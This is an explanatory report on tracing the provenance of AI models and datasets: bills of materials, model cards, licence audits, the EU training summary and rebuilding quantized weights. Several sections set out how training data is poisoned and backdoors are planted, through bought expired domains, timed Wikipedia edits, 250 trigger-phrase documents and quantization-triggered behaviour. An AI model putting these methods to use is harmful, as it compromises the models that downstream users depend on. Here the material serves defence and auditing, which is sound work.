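In CycloneDX, each model and each dataset is a component with its own entry. The software company's bill for the tax model might look like this (the hashes are invented and shortened):

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
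      "name": "tax-model",
      "version": "2",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "4be1…90c7" }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "laboratory-base-8b",
          "version": "1.0",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e27a…51fd" }]
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "tax-questions" }] },
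        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [{ "type": "Tax examination", "value": "82%" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "tax-questions",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "50,000 tax questions and answers"
    }
  ]
}
```

The "pedigree" entry names the laboratory's checkpoint as the model's ancestor. The "ref" under "datasets" points to the second component, the tax questions. The official example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* follows the same pattern for a text-to-speech model, but identifies the base model only by name and version, with links to further documents. Adding the hash is safer because a stranger can take over an abandoned name on a hub. The CycloneDX example also has entries for technical limitations, ethical risks and groups the model might harm.

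SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added one profile, or set of fields, for AI models and another for datasets. The AI profile covers a model's version, design, training settings, test results and known risks. The dataset profile covers where the data came from, how people collected and processed it, and whether it contains sensitive information. SPDX separately records links between components, such as which model another descends from or which dataset a model was trained on.

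The working group behind these profiles considered 103 possible fields and kept about a third. It made only a few compulsory, choosing those that real projects were most likely to be able to fill in. This makes the format easier to adopt, but a compliant bill can still contain little information about a model's origin. The SPDX AI Working Group publishes a minimal example that includes a model's test score and energy use, but no base model, dataset or hash.

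The conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require two licence entries for every model. The declared licence is the one the publisher states, and the concluded licence is the one the bill's author believes applies. If the software company declares a permissive licence but the laboratory's terms forbid commercial use, the bill can show both. SPDX has no such pair of entries for the base model, though one would be just as useful there. Version 3.1 may change some of this. SPDX (2026) has released a first candidate for it, which also covers hardware and services.

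### Official guidance

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out the general idea in June 2025, in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the German agency published with its partners. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed with a detailed list of what such a bill should contain. It has seven groups of entries:

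| Group | Examples of what the bill should state |
|---|---|
| The bill itself | Author, date, tool that produced it, author's signature |
| The whole system | Components, and how data flows between them |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, licence, training methods, ancestry |
| Datasets | Origin, collection method, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
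| Security | Protective measures, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | Resistance to manipulation, response time, uptime |

The list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French agency, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A model's ancestry has no entry of its own under "Models" and goes in the model's description, along with its abilities and limitations. If an issuer writes a paragraph there, a program may struggle to extract the base model from it. The first group has an entry for relationships between components, including when one is "largely derived" from another, and issuers would do better to record the base model there as well.

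In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated their general software guidance. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) also applies to AI, but adds no AI-specific entries and refers readers to the G7 list. The CISA document defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. A strict reading would exclude the laboratory's checkpoint, because a fine-tune with its own full set of weights runs without it. According to a footnote, SBOM authors should treat copied code as a dependency, and the same reasoning presumably applies to weights. A buyer can avoid this ambiguity by asking for a bill that follows the G7 wording.

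Neither document creates a legal duty. But CISA notes that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a bill of materials in their technical documentation. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted templates for documenting models and datasets.

### Finding every product with a bad component

Suppose researchers discover that the laboratory's checkpoint contains a backdoor. A bank that runs 300 AI applications needs to know which ones are at risk. Searching its disks for the checkpoint's hash would miss models fine-tuned from it. If the bank has a bill of materials for each application, a program can search the listed ancestors for that hash and identify the tax model within seconds.

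The main use of a bill of materials is to trace components. As Kainan and Hershman put it, someone who knows of a vulnerable component can ask which products include it. Airlines often could not answer that question about AOG's parts.

The search finds the quantized copy only if the volunteer's bill names both the fine-tune and the laboratory's checkpoint, or names the fine-tune and links to the software company's bill. CISA accepts such links as long as the recipient can open the linked bills. If the volunteer writes no bill, the search will miss the copy even though the company and the laboratory did everything right.

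A match also doesn't show whether a product is dangerous. A supplier of ordinary software can issue a security advisory saying that its product includes a flawed package but is not affected, perhaps because it never uses the flawed part. A supplier of fine-tuned models will find this harder to say, because further training may weaken a backdoor or leave it intact. Somebody therefore has to test each derived model, though the bank would at least know which ones to test. The G7 group says a bill of materials does not improve security enough by itself and that companies need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and advisories.

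### Why an omission is hard to notice

CISA wants bills to be complete enough that if a component is not listed, the recipient can conclude that a flaw in it does not affect them. This goal is reasonable, but it makes omissions dangerous. If the software company leaves the laboratory's checkpoint out of its bill, the bank's search for the checkpoint will not return the tax model, and the bank will keep running it.

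A missing entry also gives the buyer nothing to check. If the laboratory isn't listed in a bill of materials, the accountant has no reason to contact it.

CISA's remedy is that authors who leave a required entry empty should state whether they do not know the information or are withholding it. The earlier 2021 guidance did not clearly distinguish the two. The distinction is useful when the issuer is honest. A buyer who reads that the issuer is withholding the name of the base model can ask why, demand the name under a confidentiality agreement, or refuse the model. A dishonest issuer can still omit the base model and present its model as built from scratch.

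A signature on the bill does not show that it lists every component. CISA treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters that need their own checks, and suggests scanning the finished software for components missing from the bill. Scanners can often recognize a known package by its code, but finding an undeclared base model would require a statistical comparison of weights.

### Separating declared entries from observed ones

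Many models come without a bill of materials. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes this low use to limited awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping bills up to date. Buyers can generate a bill themselves with a program such as OWASP's, which reads a model's Hugging Face page and puts the information into the CycloneDX format. The resulting bill looks more official than the page, but its statements about the model's origin still come from the publisher.

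Some tools make this visible. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, describes kBs-aibom, which produces CycloneDX bills for AI systems while they are running. It labels attributes as declared, inferred or unresolved, and says where to find the evidence. Applied to the accountant's quantized copy, such labels might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
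| Base model | The software company's fine-tune | Declared | The volunteer's model card |
| Bits per weight | 4 | Inferred | File size and number of weights |
| Training data | Unknown | Unresolved | None found |

The accountant can see at a glance that the claim about the base model rests on the volunteer's word. An ordinary bill would present that claim the same way as the number of bits. Koch also argues that software should accept each source as evidence only for what that source can establish. For example, a bill can support the claim that a system contains a certain model, but not that the model meets the buyer's requirements.

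AIBoMGen writes the bill of materials during training. It records the dataset, the software environment and the file hashes, and signs the result. The dataset entry therefore comes from a program that read the files, which is better evidence than a form somebody filled in afterwards. As with other training records, the buyer still has to trust whoever controls the machine.

### Model cards since 2019

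Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), mainly because a model that works well on average may work badly for some people. A face-recognition program might, for example, make more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with other groups. Publishers would release a card of a page or two with each model, giving its developer, development date, version, intended uses, training data, test data, test results for different groups and ethical concerns. The card had no separate entry for a base model from another organization, because the large trade in fine-tunes of other people's models came later.

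On Hugging Face, the card is now the text on a model's main page. It begins with a short software-readable header where the publisher can name the licence, the datasets and the base model. *modelDNA* (2026) points out that the base-model entry is optional and unverified. Hugging Face once asked volunteers to help fill in missing information by hand.

Several groups have measured how much publishers write about their models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted entries in the headers of about 1.9 million models. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper about storing models efficiently, did a similar count for all the models on Hugging Face in March 2026. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used OWASP's program to generate bills of materials for models with more than 100 downloads. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026)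 tested whether a simple program could find the correct base model in the text below the header.

| Study | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* | 1,922,385 models | 29.6% name a base model, and 7.1% name a dataset |
| *TensorDex* | 2,751,212 models | 25.8% have information about the model's family |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | 39.4% name a dataset, and 16.7% give technical limitations |
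| *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* | 2,055 test cases, 94% of them fine-tunes | The text names the correct base model in 54.3% |

A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, so the share of publishers who leave out something they should have stated must be lower than 70 percent. Popular models are better documented, but TensorDex still found no family information for 54.3 percent of the most downloaded fifth, compared with more than 88 percent of models below the 40th percentile.

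Erfan and colleagues gave their bills an average score of 54.31 out of 100 for completeness. This probably overstates how much the publishers documented, because 20 of the points are for basic items, such as a serial number, that every bill contained. No model scored below 46.6. Almost every bill also had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful. Other results may understate what the publishers documented. None of the bills stated an intended use, more likely because the program failed to find this information than because every publisher left it out. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's method may affect which entries appear.

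Many of the highest-scoring models were quantized or redistributed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. The people who made the copies probably reused the original cards. If so, a high score can mean that the card describes the original model well. Its test results may be for the original weights, and the copy may be untested.

These studies mostly count missing information. They don't show how often publishers name the wrong base model, which would be more useful to a buyer. TensorDex says that ancestry information is often unreliable because people copy it from other models or edit it so that it no longer reflects the true ancestry. The test in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* comes closer to measuring accuracy, but a card fails it whether it names the wrong base model or doesn't name one.

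### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. Its model card listed it as a fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and reported very high scores, including 89.9 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 79.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Others could not reproduce these results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the published weights scored no higher on MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B and lower than the Llama 3.1 model named on the card. People who compared the weights concluded that the files were based on Llama 3. Shumer said something had gone wrong during the upload and posted new files. Users also suspected that an online version of Reflection was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologized for getting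 ahead of himself.

In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation. He denied that the online version had used Claude and said a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the scores. In the new tests, the MATH score fell to 70.8 percent and the MMLU score rose slightly. By his account, the card was false because of haste, not fraud. Either way, the card's claims did not match the files buyers could download.

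The problem came to light within days, because anyone could download the weights and run the public tests.

### Composer 2

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, announced its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without naming a base model. A user soon noticed an internal model name that referred to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, called it a "miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot said that Cursor was using Kimi under an authorized commercial arrangement.

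Robinson's figure supports Cursor's claim that it did substantial work of its own. The figure matters less to a buyer who wants to know what Composer 2 might have inherited, since a backdoor in Kimi could survive a lot of further training. A company with a rule against Chinese models could not have told from the announcement that the rule applied to Composer 2. Cursor offers the model only as an online service, so customers had no weights to compare with Kimi's, and they learned of the base model because its name had leaked.

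### What signing a card adds

A publisher can change a model card at any time, and a buyer who did not keep a copy may struggle to prove what the earlier version contained. A signature and a log entry establish who made which claims and when, and a single manifest for the card and the weights ties those claims to a particular set of files. CISA asks people who write bills of materials to issue a new version when they correct an error, and the same practice would suit model cards. Buyers who keep the old signed version could then see what changed.

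Signing the weights and model card together would have helped with Reflection 70B. If Shumer's team had done this immediately after testing, a faulty upload would have failed the signature check. If the published files had passed, the team could not have blamed the upload, and outsiders would have known that the reported scores were meant to describe exactly those files. The signature would not have revealed the bug in the testing code. The team would have signed the inflated MATH score in good faith, and a buyer would still have had to rerun the test.

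A signature would have helped Cursor's customers less, because the announcement did not name the base model and a signed announcement could have omitted it too. Buyers can address this by requiring the publisher to sign a statement that gives the base model's name and hash, says that there is none, or says that the publisher is withholding the name. A publisher that conceals its use of a base model would then have to sign a specific false statement, which is much harder to explain as an oversight.

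## Establishing where a dataset came from

The software company's bill of materials describes its training data as "50,000 tax questions and answers". A careful buyer would ask four questions about such a dataset, and each needs a different kind of record to answer.

| Question | Record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the same bytes? | A hash fixed before training | Whether the content was good when someone hashed it |
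| Where did each item come from? | A collection log | Whether the collector filled it in honestly |
| Did the company have permission to use it? | Dataset documentation, including the licence | Whether the person who granted the licence owned the text |
| What did anyone do to it afterwards? | A signed history, such as a C2PA credential | Whether somebody left out a step |

### Fixing the hash before training

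Suppose a client complains that a company trained its model on confidential letters, and an auditor asks for the training data. The company could delete the letters, hash the cleaned file, and hand over the file with its matching hash. If the company had put a hash of the original dataset in a transparency log before training began, the cleaned file wouldn't match it. The logged hash still wouldn't prove that the company trained on the original dataset. Proving that would take a record of the training run or a test of the weights.

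Hashes matter even more when a dataset is only a list of web addresses. Many image collections are too large or too legally risky to distribute, so the maintainers publish an address and a caption for each picture, and users download the pictures themselves. One such list, LAION-5B, has five billion entries. Whoever controls a listed website can replace a picture on it, which changes what users download without changing the list.

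Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could cheaply poison a dataset by buying expired domains that had hosted its pictures. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, returned an error instead of a picture, and counted requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already poisoned them this way and found none.

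The maintainer can fix this by hashing each picture when collecting it and publishing the hash beside the address, so that the user's program can discard any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues warned them. It works only if the programs check the hashes. Two older collections of faces already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

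Checking hashes also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had probably resized or re-encoded most of the others. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep them, but an attacker can design a picture to fool it.

### Content that was already bad

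If the content was already bad when somebody computed the hash, every later copy will pass the check.

This could easily happen when a dataset is collected slowly. COYO-700M, another list of pictures, took nearly a year to gather. On the day it was released, 0.1 percent of the pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. A maintainer who downloaded the pictures again at release to compute the hashes might have hashed an attacker's versions.

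Wikipedia has a similar weakness. Developers train models on its official snapshots, which a program makes twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could predict when the program would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could insert a false passage just before then. Volunteers would soon correct the live article, but the snapshot would keep the false version permanently, and everyone who downloaded it would get a file that matched the published hash. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5 percent of English articles this way, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing to prevent anything on that scale. They suggested holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release.

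### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether a few bad items among billions could do harm. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments.

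The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

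The result matters for fine-tunes too. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. The company's dataset of 50,000 tax questions falls within that range.

The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion weights. Leading models are far larger, so the claim that the number stays constant is an extrapolation for them. Writing gibberish is also a simple behavior to teach, and a subtler one might take more documents. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The team did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. The figure of 250 is therefore a reason to worry about small numbers of bad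 documents, but a dataset with fewer than 250 isn't necessarily safe.

### How many items to check

An auditor who has no trusted copy to compare with can pick items at random and read them. If *m* of the *N* items are altered, one random pick misses them with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. All of *k* picks miss with that probability multiplied by itself *k* times, so the chance of finding at least one altered item is

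1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>

For a 95 percent chance, *k* comes to roughly three times *N*/*m*. The table assumes 250 altered items.

| Items in the dataset | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | About 600 |
| 100,000 | About 1,200 |
| 10 million | About 120,000 |
| 260 million | About 3.1 million |

The last row is roughly the size of the dataset for Souly and colleagues' largest model, if an average document has 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At two minutes per check, an auditor could finish the tax questions in 20 hours, but the dataset of 10 million items would take one person about two years of full-time work.

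These numbers hold only if the auditor recognizes an altered item on sight. An auditor might recognize one made of several hundred random word fragments, but probably not a well-written tax question with an unusual phrase and a slightly wrong answer. If the auditor recognizes only one altered item in ten, the audit needs ten times as many checks. As with test questions, the auditor should choose the sample only after the company has committed to a hash.

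Spot checks are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If 1 percent of the questions had the wrong licence, 300 checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

### Collection logs and datasheets

An auditor can judge an item more reliably by comparing it with its source, and this comparison requires a collection log. For a question copied from a government website, the log should give the page's address, the time it was fetched, the program that fetched it, a hash of the page as it arrived and the terms of use displayed on the site. For a question written by a contractor, the log should identify the contractor and the contract. The collector has to record these details when collecting the item, because a web page may be gone a year later.

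Logs are easily lost when people build datasets out of other datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets and found that after several rounds of repackaging, the original sources were often lost or little known. Volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to recover them.

A dataset without a log may still have a datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. The dataset's creator answers questions about why the dataset exists, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. The creator also answers whether the dataset depends on outside websites and whether anyone guarantees that they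 will stay the same; a truthful answer would have warned people who used the picture lists.

Datasheets are still the standard recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organizations to require one before admitting any training dataset to their registries. But Gebru and colleagues stated that they did not intend datasheets for tracking provenance or as proof of what a dataset contains. They wanted creators to think about their choices and users to pick suitable data, so they opposed filling in the answers automatically.

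Creators also tend to write least about a dataset's origin. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the sections on uses and purpose were the most complete, while those on collection and processing were the least complete and often blank. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet, but these would help only if creators answered them more fully than they answer the existing questions.

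### Missing and wrong licences

Mahari and colleagues had legal experts help trace each dataset's licence back to its authors, then compared the results with what three websites showed in 2023.

| Website | No licence shown | Too permissive, by the audit's count | Restricted datasets shown as open to commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 58 of 432 |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 122 of 432 |
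| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 7 of 432 |

The audit's counts show that the third column includes datasets that had a restrictive licence from their authors but no licence shown on the website. The last column, calculated from the same counts, is narrower. Authors had limited 432 of the datasets to non-commercial or academic use, and Hugging Face showed 122 of these as open to commercial use. These 122 are the most dangerous for a company, because a missing licence at least prompts a careful buyer to ask. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for its data licence.

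Even the auditors found no licence for 31 percent of the datasets. They also counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Whether those terms bind someone who only downloads the output is disputed, so their count of restricted datasets may be too high. Even a correct licence may not cover everything in a dataset, because much of the text came from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and a dataset's creator can license only what they own.

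Newer audits cover far more data but rely more on labels. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, looked at 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from a model to an application, the developer dropped restrictive terms by choosing a permissive licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 2.3 percent of the Hugging Face datasets it checked came with both the full licence text and the required notices, compared with 74.2 percent of applications on GitHub. Both that paper and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) could trace only models that name their training data. *Don't Trust the Label* notes that such models may follow licences better or worse than the rest.

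### C2PA credentials for datasets

The software company probably edited the questions it collected before training on them. It may have removed duplicates, deleted clients' names and corrected answers. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a format called Content Credentials for recording such steps. The format is best known as a signed history attached to a photograph or video, and C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to datasets and models.

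The publisher signs a dataset's credential, which contains the dataset's hash. The credential can also list earlier files as "ingredients", each with its own hash. The credential for the cleaned questions would list the raw questions as an ingredient, and the credential for the tax model would list the cleaned questions and the laboratory's checkpoint. If a step gives the same result every time, as removing exact duplicates does, an auditor with the raw file can repeat it and compare hashes. This would expose 250 questions slipped in during the cleaning. Corrections made by hand are harder to check, because nobody can repeat them exactly.

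A dataset's credential usually goes in a separate file, as a model's signature does, because most datasets are text or binary files that, unlike image files, have no place to embed one. For a dataset in many parts, a top-level credential lists the address and hash of each part. C2PA suggests separate entries for the training data and the test data, so that an auditor who has both can look for test questions in the training data.

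C2PA's guidance goes too far in suggesting that statistical analysis of these parts of the dataset could prove that nobody cherry-picked them, because a publisher could remove inconvenient items before dividing the rest fairly. One of its examples also uses SHA-1, an old hash function with the same weakness as MD5.

### The European Union's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

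| Kind of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Only that there is some, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
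| User data | The services it came from |
| Output of other AI models | The models' names, if they are on the market |

Small companies may list fewer domains. Providers don't have to identify individual works or give hashes, and they state the total amount of text only as one of three ranges. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A publisher could learn that a provider had scraped its website heavily, but not which articles the provider used. A provider could cover the private letters with a general description that doesn't identify them.

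The template is more useful for tracing a model's ancestry, because a provider that modified someone else's general-purpose model must name that model. A summary for Cursor's Composer 2 would therefore have named Kimi. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. The software company would need a summary only if its fine-tuning changed the laboratory's model enough to make the company a provider itself.

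The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while older models have until August 2027. Large companies were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models without any meaningful summary. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and graded all five. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, scored highest. Microsoft's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Its response to a template question about training data was an assurance that Microsoft follows the law on personal information.

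Compliance improved as enforcement approached. OpenAI dated its GPT-5.2 summary July 30, 2026, three days before the Commission's AI Office gained the power to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* counted 39 summaries published by then and 20 missing. The lab criticizes Google for covering whole model families in single documents, which makes it hard to tell what went into each model. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often show important differences between related models.

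The grades measure how well providers filled in the form. Bria, which makes image models, scored highly partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. Nobody outside the company can confirm from the summary that all the data was licensed.

The AI Office will not routinely confirm it either. The European Commission says the office may verify whether a provider has completed the template correctly, but will not go through individual works or check whether a provider used specific content. This is like checking that every block of a release certificate has an entry without examining the part. The office also has few staff for its other work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its model evaluation unit at 36, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported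 that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

But the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who knows that the company trained on private letters could expose a false summary that looks complete.

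## Testing the weights against the papers

When Spirit AeroSystems could no longer trust the papers for its titanium, it tested the metal. A buyer can test a model's weights too. In re-derivation, anyone who has the inputs to a processing step can repeat it and check whether the same file comes out. A lineage test looks for statistical signs that one model came from another. The trainer can also keep evidence that lets someone else check the training later.

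### What goes into a quantized copy

The accountant runs the volunteer's 4-bit copy of the tax model, which the software company's signature doesn't cover. A signature from the volunteer would only show who made the copy. To check that the copy is faithful without trusting the volunteer, somebody has to quantize the company's weights again and compare the results.

A quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block. It stores each weight as a short whole number, called a code, which is close to the original weight when multiplied by the scale. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.131 is stored as the code 7, which represents 0.14. The program searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest total error. It can also use calibration data, which are statistics from running the model on sample text, to determine which errors matter most.

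The result therefore depends on much more than the original weights. Liu and Tsai sort the inputs into five groups:

| Input | For the volunteer's copy | Where a checker might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The software company's fine-tune at full precision | The company's or the volunteer's page |
| Recipe | How many bits each part of the model gets | The header of the quantized file |
| Calibration data | Statistics from running the model on sample text | Sometimes a separate file beside the copy |
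| Other components | Tokenizer, chat template, descriptive entries | Inside the quantized file |
| Build environment | Version of the quantizing program, compiler, type of processor, rounding settings | Usually nowhere |

### Rebuilding popular files

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a file format for running quantized models on ordinary computers with a program called llama.cpp. Two repositories contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough to pass a test that required every input to be disclosed. The files could not have passed on their own, because GGUF has no field for the build environment. Nineteen of the model cards named the version of llama.cpp, but no card gave the compiler or the type of processor. Ordinary software does much better. In tests run by Debian, a free operating system,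 more than 96 percent of packages come out identical when somebody rebuilds them.

The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, and many of these files can still be rebuilt. The weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of the repositories. To find out what else was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories. All four came from one unusually open publisher, who had released the full-precision weights and the calibration data and had named the llama.cpp version. Using only the model cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. After they supplied two settings that the cards left out, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

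One setting the cards left out was the precision used for each part of the model. They named a standard preset, but for three of the four models the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision than the preset does. A checker can read the precision actually used from the header of the finished file.

The other setting concerned rounding. To compute *a* × *b* + *c*, a processor can round both the product and the sum, or round only once, after the addition. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 by the first method and 0.0088 by the second. The compiler determines the method, and its default can differ between types of processor. The difference in results is tiny, but when two possible scales for a block are nearly tied, it can change which one is chosen, and therefore the codes in that block.

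The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its quantizing code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai's best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 parts. On arm64, the type of processor in recent Apple computers, they reproduced only five of the eight files. Two of the three failures were caused by a single part of the model, in which blocks of all zeros had received different codes with the same meaning. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the checker knows that the build environment was the same.

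Compiling llama.cpp with the combined operation turned off fixes the rounding problem. With that setting, all four formats that Liu and Tsai tested came out the same on both types of processor, and the quality of the model they measured did not change detectably. A proposal to make this setting the default was still open in September 2026.

Calibration data is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's statistics from the same sample text with the same version of the program, and none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by about one part in 18,000, yet quantizing with the recomputed statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 parts. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a copy should release the calibration file itself and its hash.

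### What an exact match proves

If the rebuilt weights match, the accountant knows that the stated program produces the volunteer's weights from the stated inputs. That step no longer depends on the volunteer's honesty, because changing even one code would have changed the hash. The accountant can also leave the rebuilding to others. Liu and Tsai suggest that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of all the inputs, and that independent rebuilders should publish their results in a transparency log. One honest rebuilder would then be enough to expose a bad copy.

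A match does not show that the original weights were safe. If the laboratory's checkpoint contained a backdoor that survived the fine-tuning, an honest volunteer would pass it on and the rebuilt copy would still match. Researchers have shown that weights can be prepared to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, and re-derivation would reproduce that misbehavior. Re-derivation also shows which calibration data the volunteer used, but not whether that data was harmless.

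In their trial, Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, because llama.cpp writes some of the user's folder names into the file's descriptive section. That section also holds the chat template, so a buyer who uses their method should check the template separately against the one the software company signed.

When an exact rebuild fails, a statistical check can judge whether the differences are small enough to be rounding, but Liu and Tsai found that a deliberate change can evade such checks, so they rely on exact matches. Rebuilding a random sample of blocks doesn't save much work. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks, and if somebody has altered 100 of them, a checker needs to rebuild roughly 810,000 for a 95 percent chance of catching one. The checker would also have to download all the original weights to confirm that they are the signed ones, and by then might as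 well rebuild everything.

### How weights reveal a shared ancestor

Outsiders can rarely repeat fine-tuning exactly, and the company may not want to share its tax questions. They can still test whether the tax model started from the laboratory's checkpoint, as the company says.

This is possible because a model's weights start as random numbers, which training gradually adjusts. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units, small calculations whose results feed into the next layer, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. Two models that started from different random numbers may learn similar things, but there is no reason for unit 17 in one to resemble unit 17 in the other. In a fine-tune, unit 17 usually still resembles unit 17 of the base model.

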